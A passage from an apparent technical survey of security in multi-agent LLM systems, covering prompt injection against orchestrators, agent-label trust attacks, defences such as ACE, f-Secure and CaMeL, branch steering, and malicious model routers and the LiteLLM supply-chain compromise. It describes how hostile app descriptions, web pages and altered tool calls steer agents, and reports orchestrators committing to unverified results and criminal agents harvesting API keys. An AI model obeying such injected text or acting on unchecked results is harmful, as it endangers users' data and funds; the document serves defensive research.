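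A run counted as a successful attack whenever the orchestrator committed to a result without verifying it, so the success rate is not the share of final answers that were wrong. Accuracy did fall well below the 80% the system achieved without attacks, and the system rarely recovered once an attack had worked.

The exact rates warrant some caution. Bappy and colleagues report 1,080 runs, but four attacks, three variants, 20 tasks and three models would make 720. They also describe prompt injection as the most effective of their four attacks, although its success rates of 61% to 72% were the lowest.

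They found signs of the same weakness in 78 of the 147 recorded runs of ordinary use described earlier. In one, the orchestrator planned four searches and then gave a final answer without doing any of them. No agent had supplied a false result in that run, so the count appears to include other kinds of unchecked conclusions. It suggests that orchestrators often skip checks even when nobody is attacking them.

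Asking several agents the same question may not protect the orchestrator, because two research agents that read the same hostile page may give the same wrong answer. Their agreement would then make the orchestrator more confident in that wrong answer.

### Trusting an agent because of its label

When agents disagree, an orchestrator must decide which to believe. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether the agents' labels affect that decision. A label could name an agent's model, describe it as advanced or economical, or indicate whether it came from the same model family as the orchestrator.

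In each task, the orchestrator could consult four agents. One had a risky goal, such as following a hostile instruction on a web page, while the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so harm could occur only if it gave an agent the job. The tests produced 27,826 valid runs with eight models as orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Three programs connected the orchestrators to their agents.

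The orchestrator obtained the risky agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly identified which agents belonged to its own family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The effect on actions was smaller, with the risky answer determining what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with correct labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

In the paper's worked examples, Mao and colleagues changed both the labels and the models behind the agents. If they did the same in the overall comparison, the different models, rather than the labels, may account for part of the increase.

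Even when another agent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still followed the risky advice or let the risky agent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases, averaged across 16 combinations of model and connecting program. In the main test, the rate was 48.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.0% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 nevertheless caused the least final harm of the eight models in that test, so these rates do not measure completed attacks. A language model scored the runs, and its judgements agreed reasonably well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

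Among tasks with at least one unsafe answer, consulting all four agents cut the share in which the orchestrator accepted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but it cut the share in which the risk spread through the system by only five percentage points. The extra agents supplied both evidence against the risky answer and support for it. With all four agents consulted and a contradiction on record, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5% if it did so afterwards.

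The ordinary code around the orchestrator affected how much of this evidence it received and could therefore consider. The orchestrator could see a safer answer in 65.6% of tasks with one connecting program, OpenCode, but in only 20.0% with another, OpenClaw.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one model, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 scores across the three programs, though final harm rose slightly in two of them. Requiring a check before any action helped with OpenCode and the third program, Pi, but made six of eight scores worse with OpenClaw, where the orchestrator often lacked the evidence for a useful check. The check also increased OpenCode's time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

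When the third defence added proof that the labels were genuine, final harm rose with all three programs. Verified labels stop an attacker from posing as a trusted model, but an agent with a genuine label may still have read a hostile web page. Mao and colleagues conclude that the proof made the risky agent more credible.

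## How can a hub route messages without being steered by them?

Hostile messages could mislead the orchestrators of IsolateGPT and Magentic-One because they read each reply before choosing the next step. A hub can avoid this by having a model plan the steps from the user's request alone, before any model reads an email, a web page or an app's output. Ordinary code then carries out the plan. It treats each reply as data of a declared type, such as a number or a date, and uses it only where the plan calls for it.

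Suppose a user asks the small firm's assistant from the earlier example to pay a printer's invoice. The plan could be a four-line program:

```
invoice = find_invoice("printer")
amount  = read_amount(invoice)
account = supplier_account("printer")
pay(account, amount)
```

No model reads the invoice until the program is complete, so a hostile invoice can't add a fifth line that emails the supplier list to a stranger, though it can still state the wrong amount.

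*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the fix for SQL injection. In that attack, someone types database commands into a website's form, and the site pastes them into its own query. Developers solved the problem with parameterized queries, which fix the structure of the query before adding the visitor's text. This works because a database language has a grammar that separates commands from data. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so a hub has to enforce the separation outside the model.

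*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to keep a hub from being steered by the messages it routes. All six share the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
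| Plan, then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before reading any results | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles references to text that only a model without tools may read | Falsify the values behind the references |
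| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and text-reading models | Change the contents of a planned call |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps taken before the deletion |

### How ACE makes and runs a plan

Li and colleagues designed ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, to withstand the three attacks they had made on IsolateGPT. It works in three phases.

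In the first phase, a language model reads only the user's request. It isn't told which apps the user has installed, so it invents "abstract apps" that would be useful. For a request to summarise a file, it might invent one app that loads documents and another that summarises text. Each has a name, a description, and declared types for its inputs and output, but no working code. The model then writes a program that uses these apps, in a restricted version of Python. The program may contain branches and loops, with limits that make it easier for other code to analyse. For example, it can't break out of a loop partway through.

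In the second phase, ACE looks for installed apps that can do the abstract apps' jobs. It first discards those whose descriptions differ too much from the abstract apps' descriptions. A language model then compares one abstract app with one installed app at a time. If they match, the model writes a short piece of code that converts inputs and outputs between the two formats.

Evaluating each app separately stops the attack in which Quick Ride's description contained an instruction for IsolateGPT's planner to leave out Metro Hail, a rival app. When the model evaluates Metro Hail, its input doesn't include Quick Ride's description. If the user wants to compare fares, the plan can call for every installed app that matches.

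Quick Ride can still misrepresent itself. A model reads its description and writes the conversion code partly from it, so a hostile description might win the app a job it shouldn't have or corrupt the code. Li and colleagues tested a different problem, a description that attacked a rival.

When several combinations of apps would work, ACE applies least privilege. It ranks one combination above another only if the privileges it needs are a strict subset of the other's. For example, it chooses apps that need file and network access over apps that need both of these plus system control. If one combination needs file and network access and another needs file access and system control, neither set of privileges contains the other, so ACE chooses between them at random.

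In the third phase, a central process runs the plan. Li and colleagues call it an orchestrator, but it is ordinary code and therefore a relay in the sense used here. It puts the program and each app in separate containers, isolated environments with limited access to the rest of the computer. The program's container can't open files or start apps, so when the program needs an app, it pauses and sends a request to the relay. The relay starts the app with only the privileges it requires, checks the types of the inputs and outputs, and returns the result to the program. Apps can't send messages directly to the program or to one another.

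This arrangement stops the other two attacks on IsolateGPT. Quick Ride can still return a warning that all fare apps are illegal, or an instruction to raise Metro Hail's fare, but none of ACE's own models reads it, and the program continues to the next line. The protection assumes that the containers isolate the apps, because Li and colleagues leave container escapes and side channels out of scope.

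### Which data may go where

A plan made from a trustworthy request can still send private data to the wrong place. ACE therefore checks the whole plan before running it. Every piece of data has a label showing how sensitive it is, and every app has a label, called its clearance, showing what it may receive. The rule is:

Data labelled *c*₁ may go to a destination labelled *c*₂ only if *c*₁ ⊑ *c*₂.

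The symbol ⊑ means "may flow into". If each label is a set of categories, such as financial, medical and personal, then *c*₁ ⊑ *c*₂ means that *c*₂ includes every category in *c*₁. An app cleared for {financial, personal} may receive {financial} data, but an app cleared only for {personal} may not. Combining data combines the labels, so a report based on someone's medical and financial records gets the label {financial, medical}.

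Li and colleagues give the example of a plan that loads the user's bank details and emails them. The check proceeds as follows:

1. The app that loads the bank details has the label {financial}, so ACE gives its output the same label.
2. The plan passes this output to an email app with clearance {personal}.
3. ACE tests whether {financial} ⊑ {personal}. It isn't, because the clearance doesn't include the financial category.
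4. ACE rejects this combination of apps before either of them runs.

If the user has another email app with clearance {financial, personal}, ACE can use that one. Otherwise it stops with an error message.

The check also catches less direct leaks. In one example, a loop sends a variable over the network and then fills it with bank details, so the first pass sends an empty string and the second sends the details. ACE analyzes the loop repeatedly until the labels stop changing, so it detects the leak on the later pass. Another example program never copies a secret but sets a second variable to "0" or "1" depending on the secret's first character. ACE gives the second variable the secret's label, because anyone who reads it learns something about the secret.

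Labelling whole apps makes ACE's rule coarse. The user may want to email bank details to an accountant, but clearing the email app for financial data would also allow it to send them to a stranger. A finer system would label each value with the people allowed to read it and check the recipient's address against that list.

### ACE's test results

Li and colleagues ran ACE on the 1,054 original InjecAgent attacks, which try to make one app's output start another app. No attacker app ran in any case, with any combination of models. ACE was less successful at completing the users' tasks:

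| Models | Found the right app | Ran it without error, once found | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o for the plan, o3-mini for matching | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B for both | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o for both | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |

The final column is roughly the product of the other two (0.821 × 0.917 ≈ 0.753 for the best pairing). GPT-4o wrote the plans in both the first and last rows, so most of the difference between those rows comes from the model that did the matching. All these models are old, and newer ones may well match apps better.

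Some failures, though, result directly from planning without seeing the installed apps. When a user asked ACE to find "my future flight", the planner invented an app that searches for flights by origin, destination and date, but the installed app looked up existing reservations. The matching model classified the two as doing different jobs, so the task failed. A planner that had seen the installed app would probably have interpreted the request correctly. In another case, ACE chose the right file-storage app but wrote conversion code that looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the result. Li and colleagues suggest that users could add detail to their requests, which might help in the first case but not the second.

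For the perfect security score, a case counted as secure if no attacker app ran, even if the user's app hadn't run either. With the best pairing, ACE found no suitable app in 17.9% of cases, or about 189, so the hostile text never arrived. In the other cases, the design kept models from reading the hostile output, so its wording could not make a model call another app. The test is good evidence that the code implements this part of the design correctly.

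The benchmark result is much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies ACE first, because the developers of a benchmark like InjecAgent wrote its fixed list of attacks before the defence existed. Narisetty and colleagues describe research on twelve earlier defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

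Those defences worked inside the model or tried to recognise hostile text, whereas ACE keeps app output away from its models. An attacker would so need a different approach, such as a misleading app description, a false value of the right type or a wrong label, none of which InjecAgent measures.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, another defence that works outside the agent's model. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model updates during the task. It cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past the model that updates the rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. However, task completion fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers used one small model and one handwritten style of attack, and they acknowledge that disguising the attack may have made it less persuasive to the agent. They also work for a firm that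 builds tools of this kind. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how such defences would perform against a determined attacker.

### f-Secure and CaMeL

f-Secure, an earlier system, makes its plan one step at a time. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024), in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, let its planner read the results of earlier steps, but only those labelled as trusted. Separate code carries out each step, and a security monitor keeps untrusted results away from the planner.

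In one example from Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, a user asks the assistant to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. The search finds two emails from colleagues, with budgets of $724 and $1,024, and one from an attacker. The monitor shows the planner only the colleagues' emails, which are enough for it to decide to notify the manager. They ran the same request on an early version of IsolateGPT, which sent the budgets to the attacker. The task needed the apps for reading and sending email, so the hub treated the theft as part of the plan.

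f-Secure's labels describe trustworthiness, while ACE's describe secrecy. If an agent merges a trusted file with an untrusted one, the result is untrusted. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao express the guarantee as an equation:

Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₂]

Here *q* is the user's request, π is a sequence of steps, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are two collections of information that differ only in their untrusted parts. The equation means that changing the untrusted information can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. When a step fails, f-Secure has the planner generate a new one, so an attacker who can make a step fail might still affect the plan, although attacks on availability are outside the paper's scope.

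On InjecAgent, no attack succeeded against f-Secure with any of four models. Without f-Secure, between 1.1% and 67.4% succeeded, depending on the model and the wording. On three sets of ordinary tasks, f-Secure with GPT-4 Turbo gave the right final answer in 95% to 100% of cases, at least as often as an unprotected system. A single configuration may not achieve both results, because the attack test labelled all tool output as untrusted, while the ordinary tasks probably used the default labels, which mark the system's own tools as trusted.

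CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is closer to ACE. Its planner writes a complete program, which an interpreter then runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes two other protections in CaMeL. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the untrusted text and returns values to the program. The interpreter also tracks each value and can refuse to pass it to a sensitive tool. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's tags record each value's origin and who may read it, so CaMeL can distinguish the accountant from the stranger, which ACE can't do.

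| | f-Secure | ACE | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | One step at a time | Complete program | Complete program |
| Results the planner may read | Trusted ones | None | None |
| What handles untrusted results | Tools, and models limited to the current step | Ordinary code and isolated apps | A model without tools |
| Labels | Trusted or untrusted | Categories of secrecy, for data and apps | Origin and permitted readers of each value |

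Narisetty and colleagues cite a 77% success rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

CaMeL's developers also demonstrated two leaks in their own system. In one, an attacker causes an error and learns something about private data from the fact that it occurred. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that most systems of this kind tolerate leaking at least one bit per run, because an observer can tell whether the program finished. One bit rarely matters, but an attacker who can trigger many runs might piece together a longer secret.

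### When the next step depends on a document

The drop from 84% to 77% may understate how much this security limits agents, because AgentDojo's tasks suit planning in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. For example, a planner can predict both steps needed to pay the bill in a named file: reading the file and sending the money. But when a user asks an agent to buy something online, the checkout page may tell it to log in first. The agent has to follow that instruction to finish the job, even though it comes from an untrusted source.

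Li, Wen and colleagues built a test from 60 tasks of this second kind, with 560 attacks. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. The researchers report that defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their ability to complete tasks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on testing such defences, their results show that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, with or without an attack. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that does nothing would get the same security score.

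The zero may partly reflect how the researchers set up CaMeL. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of this test because it needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks. To predict its own losses, a firm could count the tasks that have steps nobody can know in advance.

Defenders can respond in several ways, one of which is to put the alternatives in the plan. For example, a program can contain the instruction "if this email is a meeting request, add it to the calendar", with a quarantined model supplying only a yes or no. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea much further with agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes branches for pop-ups, failed clicks and other likely events before anything looks at the screen.

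The new plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About half of the parts in the new plans are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. It improved some small open models by up to 19%, perhaps because the method added structure to their work. Foerster and colleagues report the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, which overstates the success a user would see unless there is a way to identify the successful attempt.

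Another response is to let the planner read more, as f-Secure does with trusted results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a more permissive use of labels, in which agents may process untrusted data but the system keeps that data from reaching certain dangerous destinations. Both approaches allow more tasks but depend more on the labels being correct.

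CaMeL can also ask the user to approve an action that depends on untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues object that this lets attackers target the user with deception and brings back the fatigue that makes people approve too much. They consider tasks that require such actions the deepest open problem in the area. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

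### False values that obey the rules

Hostile content may influence which branch the program takes, even if every branch is in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their main example, the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears on a web page, and an advertiser disguises an advertisement as one. The model that analyzes the screen returns the advertisement's position, and the program follows the plan exactly by clicking on it.

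*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar attack on the same system, with GPT-5 writing the program and Claude Sonnet 4.5 finding buttons on the screen. The user wants to vote for a particular post on a forum. Using text disguised as a moderator's notice, the attacker tries to get Claude to return the coordinates of a different button, which votes against another post. Those coordinates are valid, so a type check would accept them.

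Foerster and colleagues considered catching such errors by comparing the position with the page's underlying code or by asking a second model whether the answer makes sense. They also devised an attack on each check. One puts false information in the code, and the other subtly alters an image so that the second model accepts the first model's wrong answer. They expect any defence against false values in this setting to be probabilistic, because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

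Rules work better for tools with clear arguments. In the invoice program at the start of this section, the account number comes from the firm's supplier list, so a false number on the invoice has no effect. A rule could use trust labels to enforce this by forbidding any untrusted value in the payment's account field. The amount has to come from the invoice, but the program could compare it with the purchase order or have a person check anything unusual.

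Some false values reach an agent without prompt injection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. A forged invoice that simply states the wrong amount would mislead both agents equally, so an agent could be secure by this standard and still pay it. The firm's ordinary accounting checks are responsible for preventing that payment.

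### Wrong labels

Flow rules depend on accurate labels. ACE requires the user to label every source of data, including the request itself. If the user labels the bank details as personal instead of financial, the email app in the earlier example may receive them. f-Secure lets a user trust emails from colleagues, but an intruder who takes over a colleague's account can then write directly to the planner.

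All three systems treat the user's request as trusted, even though it may contain text pasted from web pages or emails. A hostile instruction in that text would reach the planner before it wrote the plan.

The usual safeguard against forgotten labels is a cautious default. If a label is missing, the task fails, which the user will at least notice. f-Secure treats any source outside the system as untrusted unless the user says otherwise. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of Fides, another system that uses flow labels, trusts unlabeled data by default.

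Li and colleagues suggest that software could infer the labels from context. This would save work, but if a language model inferred them, its mistakes could undermine an otherwise exact check. An interface could mark pasted text as untrusted and give the planner only the words the user typed. That would help when the pasted text is material to work on, but not when it contains the task.

*The LLMbda Calculus* says that designers often relax an information-flow system's guarantee to keep the system usable, and that reviewers should examine those relaxations most closely. For a hub, this means listing every source marked as trusted, with a reason for each.

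### Text that a later model must read

Types are least useful when the result has to be free text. For example, a user might ask an assistant to email the day's schedule to a manager. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, because the plan has fixed it, but can change the body in any way. The altered body still has the type the plan requires, because it is text.

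The dual LLM pattern protects the planner from such text. A model without tools reads the calendar and writes the summary, and the planner refers to that summary by a name such as "summary 1" without seeing it. Ordinary code inserts the text when it sends the email. The manager still receives any text the hostile entry produced, and if the manager uses an assistant to read email, that text reaches another model. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude misleading summaries from what it protects against, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

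Defenders can often have models return less text. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounts department. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' design, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly listed as an invoice, but an attacker could also get a file listed by sending a real invoice. The hostile file can't affect the answers about the other files.

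If a model has to read the text, the hub can still screen it. Paul and Nandy put a check at every boundary between the agents in their financial assistant, which compared each message with an expected structure, limited its length and used a small classifier to look for instructions. The check reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. Together with signed messages, restricted tools and a detector for unusual traffic, it cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to a reported 4.2%, although the paper's figures for the four types of route average 3.2%. The researchers tested a fixed set of attacks and expect attackers who adapt to do better. Screening allows more kinds of task than ACE, but some attacks will get through.

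Saved text can also reach the planner during a later request, as it can in IsolateGPT. f-Secure stores each result in long-term memory with its label, so the monitor can also keep untrusted text out of later plans. ACE handles only single requests, and Li and colleagues leave longer conversations for future work.

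## What happens when the hub's software or operator cannot be trusted?

Fixing the plan so that untrusted text can't change it protects a hub from the messages it carries, but not from someone who controls the hub itself. That could be an intruder who has altered its code, an administrator of the computer it runs on, or the company that sells access to it. This attacker doesn't need to deceive an orchestrator, because they can rewrite its instructions or change its messages after it writes them, and a relay with no language model is just as exposed.

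Ordinary encryption doesn't prevent this. TLS, which protects most internet traffic, encrypts each link separately, so the hub decrypts what one agent sends and encrypts it again for the next.

In the earlier payment example, an attacker who controlled the small firm's hub would gain four things:

- **Plaintext.** They could read the invoice, the supplier list and every instruction.
- **Stored credentials.** They could copy any logins the hub keeps and use them from another computer, even after the firm had repaired the hub.
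- **Power to alter or withhold messages.** They could ask the user to approve a payment to the printer's real account, ending in 2093, then send the bank a different number. They could also drop a warning from the file agent.
- **Power to falsify the log.** They could record the payment as going to account 2093. An investigator would find nothing wrong until they compared the log with the bank's statement.

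The approval dialog and the stop control would also be unreliable if the hub's own code ran them.

### One spoke and the hub compared

Suppose ten agents communicate through a separate hub, and each needs one credential for its work. The hub checks who sent each message and delivers it only to the addressee. The blast radius then depends on which component the attacker controls:

| What the attacker can do | With one spoke | With the hub |
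|---|---|---|
| Read messages between a sender and a receiver | 18 of 90 ordered pairs | 90 of 90 |
| Forge messages from a sender to a receiver | 9 of 90 ordered pairs | 90 of 90 |
| Copy credentials, if each agent keeps its own | 1 of 10 | Only those that appear in messages |
| Copy credentials, if the hub keeps them all | None | 10 of 10 |
| Falsify the hub's log | Only through its own messages | Every entry |

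The spoke's 18 pairs are the nine in which it sends messages and the nine in which it receives them. If the hub broadcast every message, as Microsoft's group chat does, one spoke could read the messages of all 90 pairs.

Storing the credentials in the hub keeps them away from the agents, which read most of the hostile text, so it isn't obvious which arrangement is safer. Let *p* be the probability that an intruder takes over any given agent in a year, and *h* the probability for the hub. On average, the firm would lose 10*p* credentials a year if the agents kept them and 10*h* if the hub did, so by this measure the hub is safer whenever *h* is smaller than *p*.

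But the losses would differ in size. If *p* and *h* were both 2%, the firm would lose an average of 0.2 credentials a year either way. With the agents holding the credentials, it would have an 18% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.98^10) and almost no chance of losing all ten. With the hub holding them, it would have a 2% chance of losing all ten at once. A firm that could survive losing one credential but not all ten might accept more frequent small losses. The figures for the agents assume independent break-ins, though, and if all ten agents run the same software, a single flaw could expose them together.

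### A test of 428 model routers

The best measurements of dishonest hubs come from model routers. A router is a gateway that forwards an agent's requests to one of several language model providers and returns the replies. Developers use routers to reach many models with one API key, to save money, or to get access in regions that providers restrict.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought on the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a developer's account of the paper, describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on tasks that involved shell commands, software installation and file changes. They executed every returned tool call in a sandbox and watched for unexpected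 network connections, file changes and programs. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious cases. The researchers also let the routers see planted credentials and checked whether anyone later used them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a trigger occurred | 0 | 2 |
| Planted Amazon cloud credential later used | 0 | 17 |
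| Planted Ethereum key later drained | 0 | 1 |

The first row counts only routers that replaced a command or software package with one the attacker controlled, so harmless reformatting did not qualify.

The two routers with triggers show why a trial period proves little. One altered nothing in the first 50 requests. The other acted only on Rust or Go projects where the agent was running commands without asking for approval. Other routers may have had triggers that the tests never set off, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

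The credential results are less certain. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026) points out that a router may forward requests to another router, so any company in the chain could have leaked the planted keys. A developer chooses only the first router and can't see the rest. The 17 cases therefore show that using these services exposed credentials, but not that 17 operators stole them.

*The Cost of Proxies* also warns that the sample came from grey markets, where dishonest operators are most likely. The study did not test large commercial services or companies' internal gateways. Even for the grey market, 28 paid routers are too few to give a useful estimate of how many are bad. If they had been a random sample, finding one bad router would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 18%.

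Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that an honest operator may not be enough to make a router safe. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys where router operators trade access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the researchers could see the traffic from more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The researchers then set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other services began sending real users' traffic through them, including 440 Codex sessions that revealed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. A malicious operator in the researchers' position could have executed commands on those users' computers by changing the replies.

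### Why a client can't recognise an altered tool call

When a model calls a tool, its provider returns structured text with the tool's name and arguments. A router can change one argument, such as the software package to install, and leave the rest intact. The client receives a valid call to a tool it offers and has no original to compare it with. TLS does not reveal the change, because the developer chose the router as the endpoint and the router has a separate connection to the provider.

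Asking the model to confirm the call wouldn't help, because the question and answer would pass through the same router. Sending the original request directly to the provider wouldn't show whether the model made the call either, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues built a malicious router and ran 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. They found that none of the four checked whether a reply was authentic. The altered calls reached the client in a valid format in 100% of cases, or 99.6% when the router swapped one software package for another. A permission prompt or sandbox could still have stopped some of these calls, so the rate of successful attacks may be lower.

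*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) aims to measure what the coding agents go on to execute. It notes that their replies contain file edits and commands, so an altered reply can change the software a team is building.

A client can at least refuse dangerous calls, whoever wrote them. Liu and colleagues tested a gate that allows only listed download sites and software packages. It blocked every simple attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time, by putting the malicious program on an approved site or placing it on the computer beforehand. A detector that looked for unusual tool calls caught 89% of the simple injections, but only about half of the attacks that swapped packages or waited for a trigger.

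### The LiteLLM compromise

The routers in that study may have been malicious from the start. LiteLLM is a legitimate open-source gateway that companies run themselves, and attackers briefly turned it into a tool for stealing credentials.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public repository from which developers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions contained code in the gateway's server program that searched the computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, which first reported the compromise to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many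 companies run their software.

The second version also included a file that could run the malware without anyone starting the gateway. A mistake in this mechanism led to the malware's discovery. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the malware kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch.

Accounts differ on how the malicious code got in. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* and the paper by Liu and colleagues both say the attackers used dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that a company uses internally, and the company's installer fetches the public package by mistake.

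The other evidence points to stolen publishing credentials. LiteLLM says the attackers bypassed its normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, probably through a maintainer's account. It traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building its software. Willison (2026) also thought on the day that the attackers had probably obtained the PyPI credentials through Trivy. LiteLLM's statement is provisional because it dates from the first week of its investigation. Still, dependency confusion doesn't fit a malicious release under the project's own name.

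The difference affects which defences would have worked. Reserving internal package names prevents dependency confusion but would not have stopped this attack. Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would not have helped either, because the attackers never changed it. Fixing the exact version to install did help. LiteLLM says its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, was unaffected because it specified the versions of its components.

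The length of the exposure is also uncertain. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, which would be around 11:20 UTC. But in Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch didn't discover the malware until 11:48. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), repeat the 40-minute figure and say the packages were gone by 16:00. LiteLLM advised anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version to check their systems, and 16:00 is the safer cutoff to use.

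The malicious code could have read and altered every message that an affected gateway handled. However, LiteLLM describes only credential theft, so the incident is not evidence that anyone altered tool calls this way.

### Attacks on exposed gateways

An attacker may not need to plant any code if a gateway has a flaw or poor settings. Check Point, a security firm, found two such flaws in LiteLLM. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that one let any user, even one with read-only access, reach the administrator's functions and take over the gateway. The other let a user redirect a request to a server of their choice, and the gateway included its key for the model provider in the request. The second flaw is another confused deputy, but the attacker exploits ordinary code instead of deceiving a model.

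TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* repeats the advice to install version 1.83.9 or later, which is no longer sufficient. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a similar flaw that also exposed provider keys and affected every final release before 9 August 2026. None of the eleven flaws that a Python security database added on 1 October was recorded as affecting version 1.97.0 or later.

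Some operators don't require a login. In The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026), the security firm Intruder reports finding over 90 exposed platforms for building and managing agents. An outsider could have changed the platforms' workflows or redirected their traffic. Many of the AI projects Intruder examined don't require a login by default.

Attackers are looking for such systems. *InferD* (2026) set up a decoy LiteLLM gateway and captured attempts to run a credential-stealing program on it. The attempts abused a feature that tests the connection to a tool by starting whatever program the request names. The credential stealer also searched separate services where companies store secrets, such as Azure Key Vault.

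On Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses describes a larger campaign in which criminals ran agents with Artex, an open-source security testing tool. Amazon's decoys received requests from these agents from 3 October to 5 November 2026. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents looked for exposed AI applications, extracted keys, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The stolen keys were then used to pay for the models that carried out further thefts. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* says the attackers favoured gateways that could hold keys for several providers. Credentials are concentrated in the same way in the ten-agent example.

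The agents' records named hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents did not necessarily breach all of them. Amazon learned of the campaign because its decoys posed as services for reaching language models. The criminals' agents used these decoys as a hub, and Amazon, as the operator, read everything they sent, including their working memory.

### Signatures and encryption

Liu and colleagues want model providers to sign their replies. The client would send a random number with each request, and the provider would sign that number along with the model's name, the tool, its arguments and the reason the model stopped. The client would check the signature with the provider's public key before running anything. A router couldn't change the arguments without invalidating the signature, and the random number would prevent it from reusing an old reply. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues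 knew of no major provider that offered this.

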